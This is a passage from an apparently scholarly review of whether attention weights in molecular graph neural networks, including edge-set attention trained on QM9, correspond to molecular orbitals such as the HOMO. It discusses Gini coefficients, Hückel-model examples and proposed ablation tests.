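These populations have a Gini coefficient of about 0.22. Attention that matched the HOMO perfectly would therefore look diffuse, and a low coefficient does not mean that a model has missed the orbital. If the calculation includes butadiene's six hydrogens, which contribute nothing to this orbital, the coefficient rises to 0.69.

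The first-order formula is accurate here. Changing α by 0.1β on an end carbon shifts the HOMO energy by 0.037β, close to the predicted 0.036β. On an inner carbon, the actual and predicted shifts are both 0.014β. Changing α by a full β on an end carbon, which roughly represents replacing it with a carbonyl oxygen, shifts the energy by 0.38β, still close to the predicted 0.36β. The orbital itself changes much more. Its populations become 0.33, 0, 0.33 and 0.33, with the zero on the carbon next to the replaced atom.

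Butadiene's LUMO has exactly the same populations as its HOMO, so an attention map that matched one would match the other equally well, even though their energies differ. Comparing a map with several orbitals, not just the one whose energy the model predicts, would show whether a match is specific to that orbital.

Models that attend between bonds, such as edge-set attention, need a reference for bonds. In the Hückel model, the sensitivity of the HOMO energy to the coupling between carbons A and B is 2c_Ac_B, which is 0.45 for the outer bonds and −0.28 for the central one. Strengthening an outer bond therefore lowers the HOMO energy, while strengthening the central bond raises it. Atom populations and attention weights do not show this difference in sign.

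*Physical Pooling Functions in Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) notes that the frontier orbitals, the HOMO and LUMO, can lie on one functional group in some molecules and extend over many atoms in others. According to Klassen and von Rudorff, they rarely lie on only a small part of the molecule in QM9.

Klassen and von Rudorff also tested whether knowing the orbital's location helps to predict its energy. They summed numerical descriptions of each atom's surroundings, weighted by the orbital populations, and fitted a standard regression model. On 4,268 metal complexes averaging 73 atoms, two weighted models trained on 128 complexes predicted HOMO energies better than their unweighted versions trained on 3,414. Part of this gain arose because the populations reflect each complex's charge. On QM9, the effect of weighting on the HOMO error ranged from an 8% reduction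 to a doubling, depending on the description. A network can therefore probably predict HOMO energies on QM9 without locating the orbital precisely, which makes QM9 a weak dataset for testing whether attention locates orbitals.

### Limits of an orbital as a reference

Most reference orbitals come from density functional theory, which approximates the interactions between electrons with a formula called a functional. Some common functionals spread electrons too widely, so Chen, Kunkel and colleagues (2023) used a more elaborate one to calculate their orbitals in *Physics-inspired machine learning of localized intensive properties*. The functional that produced the training labels is the best choice for checking whether the network has picked up the orbital behind those labels, but a more accurate functional is a better guide to the real molecule.

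The populations also depend on how the calculation divides the overlap between atoms. The formula above, the Mulliken scheme, splits it equally, which can give shares below 0 or above 1. For coefficients of 1.04 and −0.20 with an overlap of 0.3, the populations are 1.02 and −0.02. The Löwdin scheme first converts the basis functions into ones that do not overlap, and gives 0.998 and 0.002. Softmax attention weights are always positive, so they could never match the negative value. Two atoms with similar populations may also rank in a different order under the two schemes.

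Orbitals with equal or nearly equal energies cause a more serious problem. Benzene has two HOMOs with the same energy. One valid pair has these populations in the Hückel model:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First HOMO | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Second HOMO | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

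Other mixtures of the two are equally valid, so the orbital that a program lists as the HOMO is arbitrary. Each orbital in the table has a Gini coefficient of 0.33, but the average of their populations has a coefficient of 0. In less symmetrical molecules, a small change in geometry can make two orbitals swap order. Klassen and von Rudorff point out that the HOMO then jumps to different atoms, although its energy changes smoothly. There is no reason to expect a network trained only on the energy to reproduce the jump. Averaging the populations of all orbitals within a small energy range would give a more stable reference.

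Finally, the atoms that hold the HOMO can differ from those that explain its energy. A fluorine atom may hold little of the orbital but still lower its energy by drawing electrons away from the carbons that hold it. A network could also highlight an amine's nitrogen, where the HOMO often lies, only because amines tend to have high HOMO energies. As with the rule-based benchmarks, a match or mismatch between the highlighted atoms and the reference doesn't by itself show how the model reached its prediction.

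### Atom contributions compared with orbitals

In *Gini in a Bottleneck*, Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2020) made an early comparison of this kind on QM9. Their network has no attention. It computes a set of features for each atom, takes the mean and the maximum of each feature over the molecule, and multiplies the results by output weights. To make those weights unequal, they divided the training loss by g¹⁰, where g is the weights' Gini coefficient. About a dozen features then determined the HOMO prediction. A high Gini coefficient here means that few features matter, but each can still draw on every atom.

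The penalty left the HOMO error almost unchanged, moving it from 0.00609 to 0.00606 hartrees. The new error is about 0.16 electronvolts, more than five times GeoT's. The LUMO error rose slightly, from 0.00681 to 0.00716 hartrees.

As a stand-in for the HOMO, Henderson and colleagues used the condensed Fukui function,

f⁻_A = ρ_A(N) − ρ_A(N − 1)

where N is the number of electrons in the molecule and ρ_A is the number on atom A. It measures how much of a removed electron comes from each atom. If the other orbitals stayed the same when the electron left, this would equal the HOMO population, but in a real molecule they adjust. A similar function for an added electron represents the LUMO.

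They illustrated the match with one molecule, in which the hydroxyl group had both the lowest Fukui value and the smallest contribution to the predicted HOMO energy. Without a correlation over many molecules, this shows only that agreement is possible. Henderson and colleagues (2021) added a second penalty that makes the learned features orthonormal, meaning independent of each other and equal in length. Molecular orbitals, which have this property, inspired the idea, but the tests involved known molecular fragments and the preferences of 15 medicinal chemists, not orbitals.

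Kotobi, Singh and colleagues (2023) made a much larger comparison in *Integrating Explainability into Graph Neural Network Models*, using X-ray absorption spectra. An X-ray can move an electron from a core orbital, close to a carbon nucleus, into an empty virtual orbital. Each peak in the spectrum therefore involves particular atoms. Kotobi and colleagues calculated spectra for 56,000 QM9 molecules and trained three networks to predict them. For each peak, they used orbital populations and transition strengths to label every atom as involved or not. They calculated the AUROC of class activation mapping (CAM) scores against these labels.

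| Network | Attention | Average spectral error | AUROC for core and virtual orbitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No | 0.047 | Average near 0.5 |
| GraphNet | No | 0.042 | Median above 0.7 |
| GATv2 | Yes | 0.031 | Median above 0.7 |

GCN predicted the spectra almost as well as GraphNet, but its atom scores matched the orbitals no better than chance. A model can therefore predict accurately even when its attributions disagree with the physics. GCN may have relied on other atoms, or its final vectors may have mixed information from different atoms so thoroughly that CAM could not separate their contributions.

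Kotobi and colleagues credit attention with improving the attributions and cite Wiegreffe and Pinter for the view that attention makes models more interpretable. But Wiegreffe and Pinter did not compare the interpretability of models with and without attention. GraphNet also matched the orbitals without using attention, and the scores for GATv2 come from CAM, not from its attention weights.

For GATv2, the AUROC for virtual orbitals was 0.83 in the tenth of molecules with the best-predicted spectra and about 0.6 in the worst-predicted tenth. Kotobi and colleagues infer that a model captures the orbitals better as its predictions become more accurate. Alternatively, molecules with simple spectra may be easier both to predict and to explain.

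### Readout weights and the location of the HOMO

The work of Chen and colleagues is closer to attention, because their readout gives each atom a softmax weight. A network assigns atom i an energy εᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and predicts the HOMO energy as

E = Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ

They illustrate the need for weights with a water molecule and a carbon dioxide molecule far apart. Removing an electron takes 12.6 electronvolts from water and 13.8 from carbon dioxide. The correct value for the pair is 12.6, because the electron leaves the water. A model gets this value if it gives all the weight to the water, whereas equal weights on all six atoms would give 13.2.

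Chen and colleagues trained the weights in two ways. In the weighted average (WA), the network learns them from HOMO energies alone. In the orbital-weighted average (OWA), it also learns from the calculated fraction lᵢ of the HOMO on each atom. The loss for one molecule is then

a(E_ref − Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ)² + b Σᵢ (lᵢ − wᵢ)²

where E_ref is the calculated HOMO energy and the constants a and b balance the two aims.

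For the test, they created 21,081 molecules by attaching functional groups to chains of two to eight carbons, so that some HOMOs sit on one group and others spread along the chain. They correlated the weights with the HOMO fractions in the 3,867 test molecules with the most spread-out orbitals and the 539 with the most localised. The OWA correlations were all close to 1. The WA correlations were moderate to high for localised orbitals, and nearly all were above 0.5 for spread-out ones. A third method, which calculates the weights directly from the atom energies, did worst, especially for localised orbitals.

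The WA result is the more informative one because that network was trained on energies alone, without orbital data. It is the best evidence among these studies that softmax weights trained this way can identify the HOMO. The correlations need a baseline, however, because hydrogens often have almost none of the HOMO. In butadiene, weights of 0.25 on each carbon and 0 on each hydrogen have a correlation of 0.87 with the Hückel populations, although they only separate carbon from hydrogen. Calculating the correlation over heavy atoms alone would be a stricter test.

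Accurate predictions also do not require the weights to match the orbital. If a network gives every atom the same εᵢ, equal to the HOMO energy, any set of weights produces the right answer. OWA was sometimes more accurate than a model that used the exact HOMO fractions as its weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that this was because OWA's weights departed from those fractions where doing so improved the energy prediction.

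Buterez, Janet and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling local and general quantum mechanical properties with attention-based pooling*, replaced the single weight per atom with a full attention readout. This readout applies self-attention between the atoms, then uses learned query vectors to combine the result into one vector for the molecule. They compared it with simpler readouts on OE62, a dataset of about 62,000 organic molecules from crystal structures. All the models used SchNet, a message-passing network, to produce the atom vectors. The table gives the average error in electronvolts.

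| Readout | HOMO energy | LUMO energy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.266 | 0.165 |
| Average | 0.144 | 0.139 |
| OWA | 0.114 | 0.128 |
| Attention | 0.112 | 0.101 |

Attention and OWA performed about equally on HOMO energy, with a difference no larger than the variation between random splits of the data. Attention was clearly better on LUMO energy. It used no orbital data, but the readout in the table has 14.2 million parameters, compared with 0.48 million in the rest of the network.

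Buterez and colleagues compared only prediction errors and did not compare attention weights with orbitals, so their results do not show that the attention readout learned to locate the orbitals. Attention also reduced SchNet's error on the total energy of drug-like molecules by 59%, and every atom contributes to that property. The gain may therefore come mostly from a more flexible readout. Any weights extracted from the readout would also apply to vectors that self-attention had already mixed.

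The names of a model's parts are also not evidence of what those parts represent. The model in *Transferable machine learning of excited-state dynamics with extremal pooling* (2026) calculates "HOMO" and "LUMO" contributions for each atom and combines them into an excitation energy. It is not trained on the two orbital energies, and the labels refer to roles in the formula, not to specific orbitals.

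### Attention trained to match orbital overlap

Some designers build orbital information into self-attention itself. They add a multiple of the overlap between two atoms' orbitals to the attention score, and include a penalty in the training loss such as

Σᵢⱼ (aᵢⱼ − Sᵢⱼ)²

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and Sᵢⱼ is the overlap, often rescaled, for a bonded pair. After this training, a high correlation between attention and overlap shows that the penalty worked. It is not independent evidence that the network discovered the physics, and it does not show that the predictions depend on the overlap. The same is true of the near-perfect correlations for OWA. If the penalty is strong in the early layers and weak in the later ones, any decline in agreement with depth is also part of the design.

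Two controls would be more informative. Training the same network without the overlap terms would show whether the agreement arises without them, a test the WA model provided for orbital fractions. Training it with the overlaps shuffled between bonds would show whether their physical content improves the predictions or whether any similar constraint would improve them as much.

Overlap also differs from the HOMO as a reference. It depends on which atoms are neighbours and how far apart they are, but not on which orbitals hold electrons. Attention that followed overlap would mostly reproduce the pattern of bonds, which many graph transformers already receive as input.

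### Attention and distance in a transformer without a graph

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, a later version of *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with no such guidance. The model receives each atom's element and coordinates, plus the molecule's charge and spin, but no bonds. It learns to predict energies and forces from OMol25, a large dataset that ranges from biomolecules to metal complexes.

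Average attention between atoms falls with distance r, roughly as 1/r² in the early layers and 1/r in the later ones. Kreiman and colleagues compare these rates with electrostatic forces, which fall as 1/r², and electrostatic energies, which fall as 1/r. Beyond about 20 ångströms, attention levels off, probably because the data contain few pairs of atoms that far apart.

Molecule size could produce part of this decline. Equal attention gives each atom a weight of 0.1 in a molecule of 10 atoms and 0.01 in a molecule of 100. Only large molecules contain widely separated pairs of atoms, so the average weight would fall with distance even if attention were equal within each molecule. Plotting equal weights for the same molecules would show how much of the decline the network learned.

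A second experiment is more convincing because Kreiman and colleagues chose the physical law themselves. They kept real molecular geometries but replaced the energies with the sum of 1/r^k over all pairs of atoms, with k equal to 1, 2 or 4, and trained a separate model for each law. The rate at which attention fell with distance closely followed the true exponent (R² = 0.98). The fitted exponents were far from the true ones when there was little data, but approached them as the data and the models grew. Molecule size cannot explain this result, since the geometries came from the same source for all three laws. The experiment shows that attention can reflect the form of an interaction when the energy is a simple sum over pairs, which a HOMO energy is not.

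The averages hide large differences between heads and layers. One head in the first layer attends almost entirely to the nearest atom, another in a later layer attends most at about 5 ångströms, and a third gives more attention to more distant atoms. In the first nine layers, atoms attend mainly to other atoms. After that, much of their attention moves to inputs that represent the whole molecule, such as its charge, or that only separate parts of the input. These inputs attended mostly to atoms in the first nine layers, so Kreiman and colleagues suggest that they store information for the atoms to retrieve later. If so, a map of attention between atoms would not show this route. But these inputs may instead contribute little despite their large weights, as BERT's separator token does.

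The study's comparison of attention distance with two physical couplings is partly based on orbitals. For each atom, Kreiman and colleagues found the radius that contains 90% of its attention to other atoms. They calculated the same radius for each coupling between atoms i and j:

- short range: Σ |P̃_μν|, with μ on atom i and ν on atom j
- long range: |qᵢqⱼ|/rᵢⱼ

P̃ is the Löwdin density matrix, which combines all the occupied orbitals, and q is an atom's partial charge. In the early layers, where attention matched the short-range reference, the radius hardly depended on how crowded an atom's surroundings were. In the later layers, it grew for isolated atoms, as it did in the long-range reference.

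This comparison does not test agreement with the HOMO. In the Hückel model of butadiene, the occupied orbitals together place exactly one electron on each carbon, while the HOMO is larger on the end carbons. A single radius also does not show which atoms receive the attention. Swapping the attention weights of two atoms at the same distance does not change the radius, even if only one of them is strongly coupled to the central atom.

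## Attention by layer in a model of molecular energies

Buterez and colleagues used the Gini coefficient and calculated orbitals to interpret attention in their 2025 *Nature Communications* article on edge-set attention. They analysed two models trained on QM9, one that predicts HOMO energy and one that predicts U₀, a molecule's internal energy at absolute zero. The analysis is a short part of the article, which mainly concerns accuracy on 70 tasks, and it does not appear in a November 2024 version of the preprint.

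### How edge-set attention works

In edge-set attention, bonds attend to other bonds. Each bond starts with a vector that joins the features of its first atom, its second atom and the bond itself:

xᵢⱼ = nᵢ ‖ nⱼ ‖ eᵢⱼ

A bond's vector therefore describes both of its atoms before any attention is applied. Each bond also appears to enter the network twice, once in each direction. Buterez and colleagues give the largest number of edges in QM9 as 56, and its largest molecules have 29 atoms. A 29-atom molecule with no rings has 28 bonds, half of 56. Methanol (CH₃OH) has five bonds (three C–H, one C–O and one O–H), so the network would process it as ten elements.

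In a masked layer, a bond can attend only to itself and to bonds that share an atom with it. In methanol, for example, the O–H bond can attend to the C–O bond but not to the C–H bonds. An unmasked layer has no such limit. Otherwise, both kinds of layer work much like a Graphormer layer, with residual connections around the attention heads and the feed-forward network.

After the last of these layers, the network adds the original bond vectors to the output and pools the resulting vectors into a representation of the molecule. The pooling uses a small set of learned vectors called seeds, typically 32, as queries. For each seed, the network calculates a weighted average of the bond vectors. The seeds are the same for every molecule, but the weights differ because the keys come from the bonds. Further self-attention can mix the 32 results before the network sums or averages them.

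For QM9, the order of the layers was MMMMMMSPS, which means six masked layers (M), one unmasked layer (S), the pooling (P) and another unmasked layer in which the seeds' results attend to each other. The seven layers before the pooling form the encoder. Mixing masked and unmasked layers can improve accuracy. On BBBP, the order MMMMSPS had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.845, compared with 0.782 for five masked layers followed by pooling. A coefficient of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

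The Gini analysis covers only the seven encoder layers, not the pooling weights, which set how much each bond vector contributes to the representation of the molecule. Because the network adds the original bond vectors back before pooling, information about a bond can also reach the prediction without passing through attention in the encoder.

### The expected contrast

HOMO energy is intensive and internal energy (U₀) is extensive, so two identical molecules far apart have the same HOMO energy as one molecule but twice the internal energy. Buterez and colleagues reasoned that the HOMO can lie in one region of a molecule, while the internal energy should be evenly distributed across all the atoms. They therefore expected a few attention weights to dominate in the HOMO model and the weights in the U₀ model to be roughly uniform. They had already distinguished local from general properties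 in their 2023 work on attention readouts.

The next table gives the root mean squared errors over five training runs. Atomisation energy is U₀ minus the energies of the separate atoms.

| Property | Edge-set attention | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| HOMO energy | 0.103 ± 0.003 | 0.099 ± 0.001 (PNA, a message-passing network) |
| U₀ | 4.78 ± 0.67 | 14.50 ± 4.34 (GraphGPS) |
| Atomisation energy | 0.241 ± 0.006 | 0.289 ± 0.004 (Graphormer) |

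Of these three properties, edge-set attention had its largest advantage on U₀.

### What the Gini coefficients show

Buterez and colleagues averaged the attention weights over the heads in each layer, calculated Gini coefficients and plotted a histogram for each layer and property. They describe the attention as evenly spread at the start in both models. In the HOMO model it became progressively more concentrated until the last layer. In the U₀ model it was most dispersed in the later layers.

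The article gives neither an average Gini coefficient for any layer nor the number of molecules in the histograms, so readers can compare the direction of the trends but not their size. If attention in the first layer was already nearly even, it had little room to become more even, and most of the contrast must come from the HOMO model.

The design's strength is that it compares two properties on the same type of molecules with the same architecture. Molecule size or the mask could raise the coefficients in the HOMO model, but they would have the same effect in the U₀ model. The comparison also shows that depth alone does not concentrate attention. Without the U₀ model, depth would be a plausible explanation, because attention also became sparser after the first layer in *GraphiT*'s model of mutagenicity. The sparser attention in that model could also have a localised cause, since all the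 carbon atoms in an example molecule attended to the nitrogen of a nitro group in the last layer.

The mask still affects the absolute values and the comparison between layers. The table shows the Gini coefficient that equal attention would have in a masked layer for methanol, depending on which entries the calculation includes. The last column includes padding because Buterez and colleagues describe padding every molecule's input to the largest size in the dataset, 56 elements for QM9.

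| Attending bond | Permitted elements | Permitted only | All ten elements | All 56 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C–H | 8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| C–O | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| O–H | 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

If Buterez and colleagues had included the padding, the first layer would have looked highly concentrated in both models. They describe it as evenly spread, which suggests that they left out the padding and probably the masked zeros, although they do not state this in the article. The first six layers have the same mask, so a change of mask could explain a jump at the seventh layer but not a trend across the first six.

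Averaging over heads is a more serious problem because its effect may differ between the two properties. Buterez and colleagues chose 8, 16 or 32 heads for each dataset. If the heads focused on the same bonds in the HOMO model but on different bonds in the U₀ model, averaging could produce the contrast even if individual heads were equally concentrated in both.

The seventh layer's output may not determine its weights either. An average QM9 molecule has about 18 bonds, or 36 elements. The network widths and head counts that Buterez and colleagues considered give each head between 8 and 64 dimensions. If a head has 32 dimensions or fewer, other weights on those 36 elements would give exactly the same output and could have a different Gini coefficient.

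The later layers of the U₀ model may have learned to spread their attention evenly, or training may have changed it very little. Before training, a network's queries and keys often give similar scores, which softmax turns into nearly equal weights. Measuring attention in an untrained copy of each model would help to distinguish these explanations.

Buterez and colleagues do not report such a control, or whether the patterns recurred across the five training runs. The runs differed in accuracy, and their attention patterns could differ too. The standard deviation of the U₀ error was 14% of its average, compared with 3% for HOMO energy.

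The numerical range of the two targets could also matter. Methanol's U₀ is about −115 hartrees (one hartree is 27.2 electronvolts), while its HOMO energy is a fraction of a hartree. Buterez and colleagues limited the size of the gradients during training. Unless they first rescaled the targets, this limit could have affected the U₀ model much more often than the HOMO model and changed how its attention developed.

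### Whether atoms share the total energy equally

The expectation for U₀ depends on internal energy being evenly distributed across atoms. A simple calculation for methanol, using the approximate energies of isolated atoms, suggests otherwise. The calculation is not from Buterez and colleagues.

| Atom | Energy (hartrees) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | −75 | 65% |
| Carbon | −38 | 33% |
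| Each of four hydrogens | −0.5 | 0.4% |

By magnitude, the six energies have a Gini coefficient of

(−5 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 38 + 5 × 75) / (6 × 115) = 0.70

The maximum Gini coefficient for six atoms is 0.83, so this distribution is very uneven. Bonding changes the total by less than 1%, too little to make the distribution even. Most of the inequality is between hydrogen and the heavier atoms. For carbon and oxygen alone, the coefficient is 0.16.

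The same calculation for butadiene gives 0.58 over all ten atoms, compared with 0.69 for the HOMO populations. If attention followed these shares, the HOMO and U₀ models would look fairly similar on this molecule.

However, attention does not have to follow energy shares, because value vectors and later layers also carry information about energy. Suppose a network attends between atoms and each atom's value is its energy. Equal weights of 1/6 on methanol's six atoms give the average, −19.2 hartrees, which a later layer can multiply by six to get about −115. Attention can therefore be perfectly even when the atoms' energies are very uneven. Buterez and colleagues may have predicted the right pattern for U₀, even though their reason for expecting it is doubtful.

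To multiply by six, the network needs the number of atoms, which an average does not contain. For example, cyclopropane (C₃H₆) and cyclohexane (C₆H₁₂) both have two C–H bonds for every C–C bond, and each type of bond has the same types of neighbours in both molecules. If the input features do not include ring size, softmax averages over the bonds would be identical for the two molecules, although cyclohexane has about twice the energy.

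The padding could supply the missing information. The published formula for an unmasked layer has a mask of zeros, which would allow attention to the empty positions too. With equal weights on all 56 positions, methanol's ten elements would receive 18% of the attention and a molecule with 20 elements would receive 36%, so the output could reflect the size of the molecule. If the software works this way, evenly spread attention would directly help predict U₀, and an analysis should report how much attention goes to empty positions.

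The original premise fits atomisation energy better, especially because the model applies attention between bonds. Typical bond energies are 413 kilojoules per mole for C–H, 358 for C–O and 463 for O–H. With these values, the Gini coefficient for methanol's five bonds is only 0.04. Buterez and colleagues also trained edge-set attention on atomisation energy, so they could repeat the analysis with a property that is spread almost evenly over the bonds.

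The accuracy results give another reason to prefer atomisation energy. The error for U₀ was about 20 times the error for atomisation energy, although the two targets differ only by a fixed amount for each atom of a given element. If the U₀ model had accounted for those amounts exactly, its error would have been about as small. Most of its error therefore probably comes from the part of U₀ that depends only on how many atoms of each element a molecule contains. That model's attention may reflect counting atoms more than how energy is distributed within the molecule.

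### Comparing highly weighted bonds with orbitals

In their second analysis, Buterez and colleagues examined whether the bonds with the highest attention scores in the HOMO model contribute to molecular orbitals calculated from the three-dimensional structures in QM9. They conclude that the model learned physically relevant relationships for a variety of molecules, and refer to the supplementary information for the protocol and pictures. In the article, they do not name the molecules or report a correlation, an AUROC or any other score for the match.

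A score is important because randomly chosen bonds might match the orbital too. Butadiene has three C–C bonds and six C–H bonds. In the Hückel model, each carbon holds at least 14% of the HOMO, so every bond includes an atom with a substantial part of it. If one such atom is enough for a match, every bond matches. If both atoms must hold part of the orbital, only the three C–C bonds match, and a random bond has a one-in-three chance. Using all the occupied orbitals instead of the HOMO alone would make the test even easier to pass, because every bond contributes to at least one of them.

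The result also depends on how the analyst converts attention scores for pairs of bonds into a list of single bonds. Selecting the receiving bond, the attending bond or both could produce three different lists.

The HOMO model's input is the two-dimensional graph, without atomic coordinates, which limits how well its attention can match an orbital. Methanol's three methyl hydrogens are identical in the graph, so the network must give their bonds equal attention. In the molecule's most stable shape, one of these hydrogens lies in the same plane as the carbon, the oxygen and the hydroxyl hydrogen. The HOMO is mainly a lone pair on the oxygen and changes sign across that plane, so the hydrogen in the plane has essentially none of the orbital, while the other two have some. No attention map from this model could match all three hydrogens, so a fair comparison would first average the orbital populations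 of atoms that are equivalent in the graph.

Even a close match would support the physical claim but not the ranking claim, because Buterez and colleagues do not report ablating the highly weighted bonds.

### A stronger test

A follow-up study could use *ESA*, a packaged version of edge-set attention on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One setting switches between attention among edges and attention among nodes, and another controls the order of the layers.

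1. **Train the models and controls.** Train separate models for HOMO energy, U₀ and atomisation energy from at least five random starting points, after rescaling each target to the same mean and spread. Keep an untrained copy of each. The other 16 properties in QM9 would make the comparison more informative. For example, rotational constants do not add up over atoms but depend on all of them, so they can help to separate the effect of an intensive property from that of a localised one. Internal energy at room temperature, enthalpy and free energy are so close to U₀ that the attention patterns for all four should be similar.

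2. **Measure concentration in each molecule.** For every head and attending element, calculate the Gini coefficient over the permitted entries only, then average the coefficients within each layer. Subtract the U₀ model's result from the HOMO model's result for the same molecule. The average difference in each layer, and the share of molecules in which it is positive, would replace a visual comparison of histograms. Repeating the calculation with head-averaged weights would show how much of the contrast comes from averaging.

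3. **Compare attention with the orbital in each molecule.** Calculate how much attention each atom receives and correlate it with the atom's HOMO population, using heavy atoms only. Kotobi and colleagues used AUROC for a similar comparison, which would also work here after labelling the atoms that hold a substantial part of the HOMO. Equal attention, the untrained model and the U₀ model provide baselines. The HOMO model's attention should match the HOMO better than it matches other orbitals.

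4. **Compare the two Gini coefficients.** Calculate one coefficient for the attention that the atoms receive and another for their HOMO populations, then correlate the two across molecules of equal size. In a molecule with 18 atoms, a HOMO shared equally by two atoms has a coefficient of 0.89, and one shared equally by nine has a coefficient of 0.50. If attention is concentrated because the orbital is, it should be more concentrated in the first molecule. The correlation should be weaker in the U₀ model.

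5. **Remove the most-attended bonds.** Block attention to the top 10% of bonds in every encoder layer and in the pooling, and measure how much the predicted energy changes. Compare the result with the effect of blocking random bonds of the same type and with the same number of neighbours.

The third step is simpler in a model with attention among atoms. In a model with attention among bonds, an analyst has to divide each bond's attention between its two atoms, which can create misleading scores. Suppose methanol's O–H and C–O bonds each receive 40% of the attention and the three C–H bonds share the remaining 20%. An equal split gives the oxygen 0.40, the carbon 0.30 and the hydroxyl hydrogen 0.20, although that hydrogen has almost none of the HOMO. Atoms with more bonds would also tend to score higher, as in Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' conversion.

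The ablation has a precedent in *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer’s Stage Assessment*, which uses graphs of connections between brain-measurement channels. To avoid treating attention as causal importance, the study removes the 10% of edges with the highest importance scores. For graph attention networks, these scores are attention weights averaged over heads.

For edge-set attention, the experimenter would have to block both copies of each bond. The experimenter would also have to block the pooling attention, because the network adds the original bond vectors back at that point. Even then, the ablation would remove a bond but not its atoms. If the experimenter blocked methanol's C–O bond, the O–H vector would still describe the oxygen, and the C–H vectors would still describe the carbon. A small effect could therefore mean that neighbouring bonds supplied the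 same information. Blocking all the bonds of one atom at a time would test for this, and a model with attention among atoms would avoid the duplication.
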